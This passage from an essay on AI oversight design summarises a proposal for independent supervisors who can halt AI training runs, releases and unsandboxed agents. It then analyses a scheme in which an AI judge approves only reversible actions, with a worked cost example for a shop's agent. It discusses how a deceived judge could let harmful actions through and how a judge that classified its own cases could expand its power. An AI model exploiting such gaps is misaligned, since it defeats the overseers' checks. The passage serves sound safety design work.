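Rosenbacke and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that evaluators who can only warn have too little power. In their view, control includes being able to prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome. They note that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access employees have, but argue that these evaluators would be auditors because they could not stop anything.

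They prefer the model of bank supervision, in which the bank doesn't pay its supervisor directly and the supervisor can escalate from questions to orders. In an AI company, an independent supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and a fund that all participating companies pay into would cover supervisors' salaries.

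The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues is close to the circuit-breaker position, because a supervisor could halt a release but not order one. They cite the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could stop official acts but not run the government, and the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, but only an independent body could extend it, and the company could appeal.

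The supervisor chooses when to stop, whereas a critic only raises a flag and a fixed rule acts on it. That discretion helps with unforeseen dangers, but it can go unused. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act as well.

Another of their measures comes closer to approval. Each company would publish the checks it must finish before its next major step, and the supervisor would verify that it had done so. This works like a critic's receipt if the supervisor confirms only that the checks took place, but the company needs the supervisor's approval if the supervisor also decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

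The paper supports its case with 50 historical mechanisms, which it presents as illustrations and not as proof that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Approval for reversible actions only

A mixed design lets a judge approve actions that are easy to undo and reserves the others for an authoriser. Let $J$ be the actions the judge approves and $R$ the actions that ordinary code has classed as reversible. With $P$ as the permitted set and $F$ as all the flagged actions, the agent may carry out

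$$A = \big(P \cup (J \cap R)\big) \setminus F$$

A deceived judge can now let any unflagged action in $R$ go ahead, but it cannot clear a critic's flag or allow anything outside $R$ that $P$ does not already permit.

For the shop, the judge might approve changes to a test server or edits to product pages whose earlier versions are saved. It could approve installing the patch only if the shop could restore the old software without losing orders placed after the installation.

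Suppose the agent makes 500 requests a day that the code has classed as reversible, and a person would need a minute to review each one. The judge saves more than eight hours of work a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the judge misses 17% of those, it approves a harmful action about every 12 days. If each repair takes two hours, that averages ten minutes a day.

Now suppose one in ten of those harmful actions turns out to be permanent and costs 1,000 hours of work. The average loss is 8.5 hours a day, which cancels the saving. The classification of actions as reversible can therefore matter more than the judge's accuracy, and the design needs several conditions:

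- Ordinary code decides which actions are reversible, because a judge that could classify its own cases could expand its own power.
- The shop has tested the undo, and someone is likely to notice a mistake before the undo expires.
- The code treats messages to customers and disclosures of private data as irreversible, even if the system can delete its own copy.
- A limit applies to the total effect of the judge's approvals. The shop could correct one wrong price easily, but not 10,000 wrong prices after customers have placed orders.
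- A named person owns the delegation, reviews a random sample of the approvals and has to renew it by a set date.

These conditions would let the shop test a judge where its mistakes would do limited harm. A good record on product pages would still be weak evidence for letting the judge approve changes to the payment server, where harmful requests may look different and a single mistake could do far more harm.
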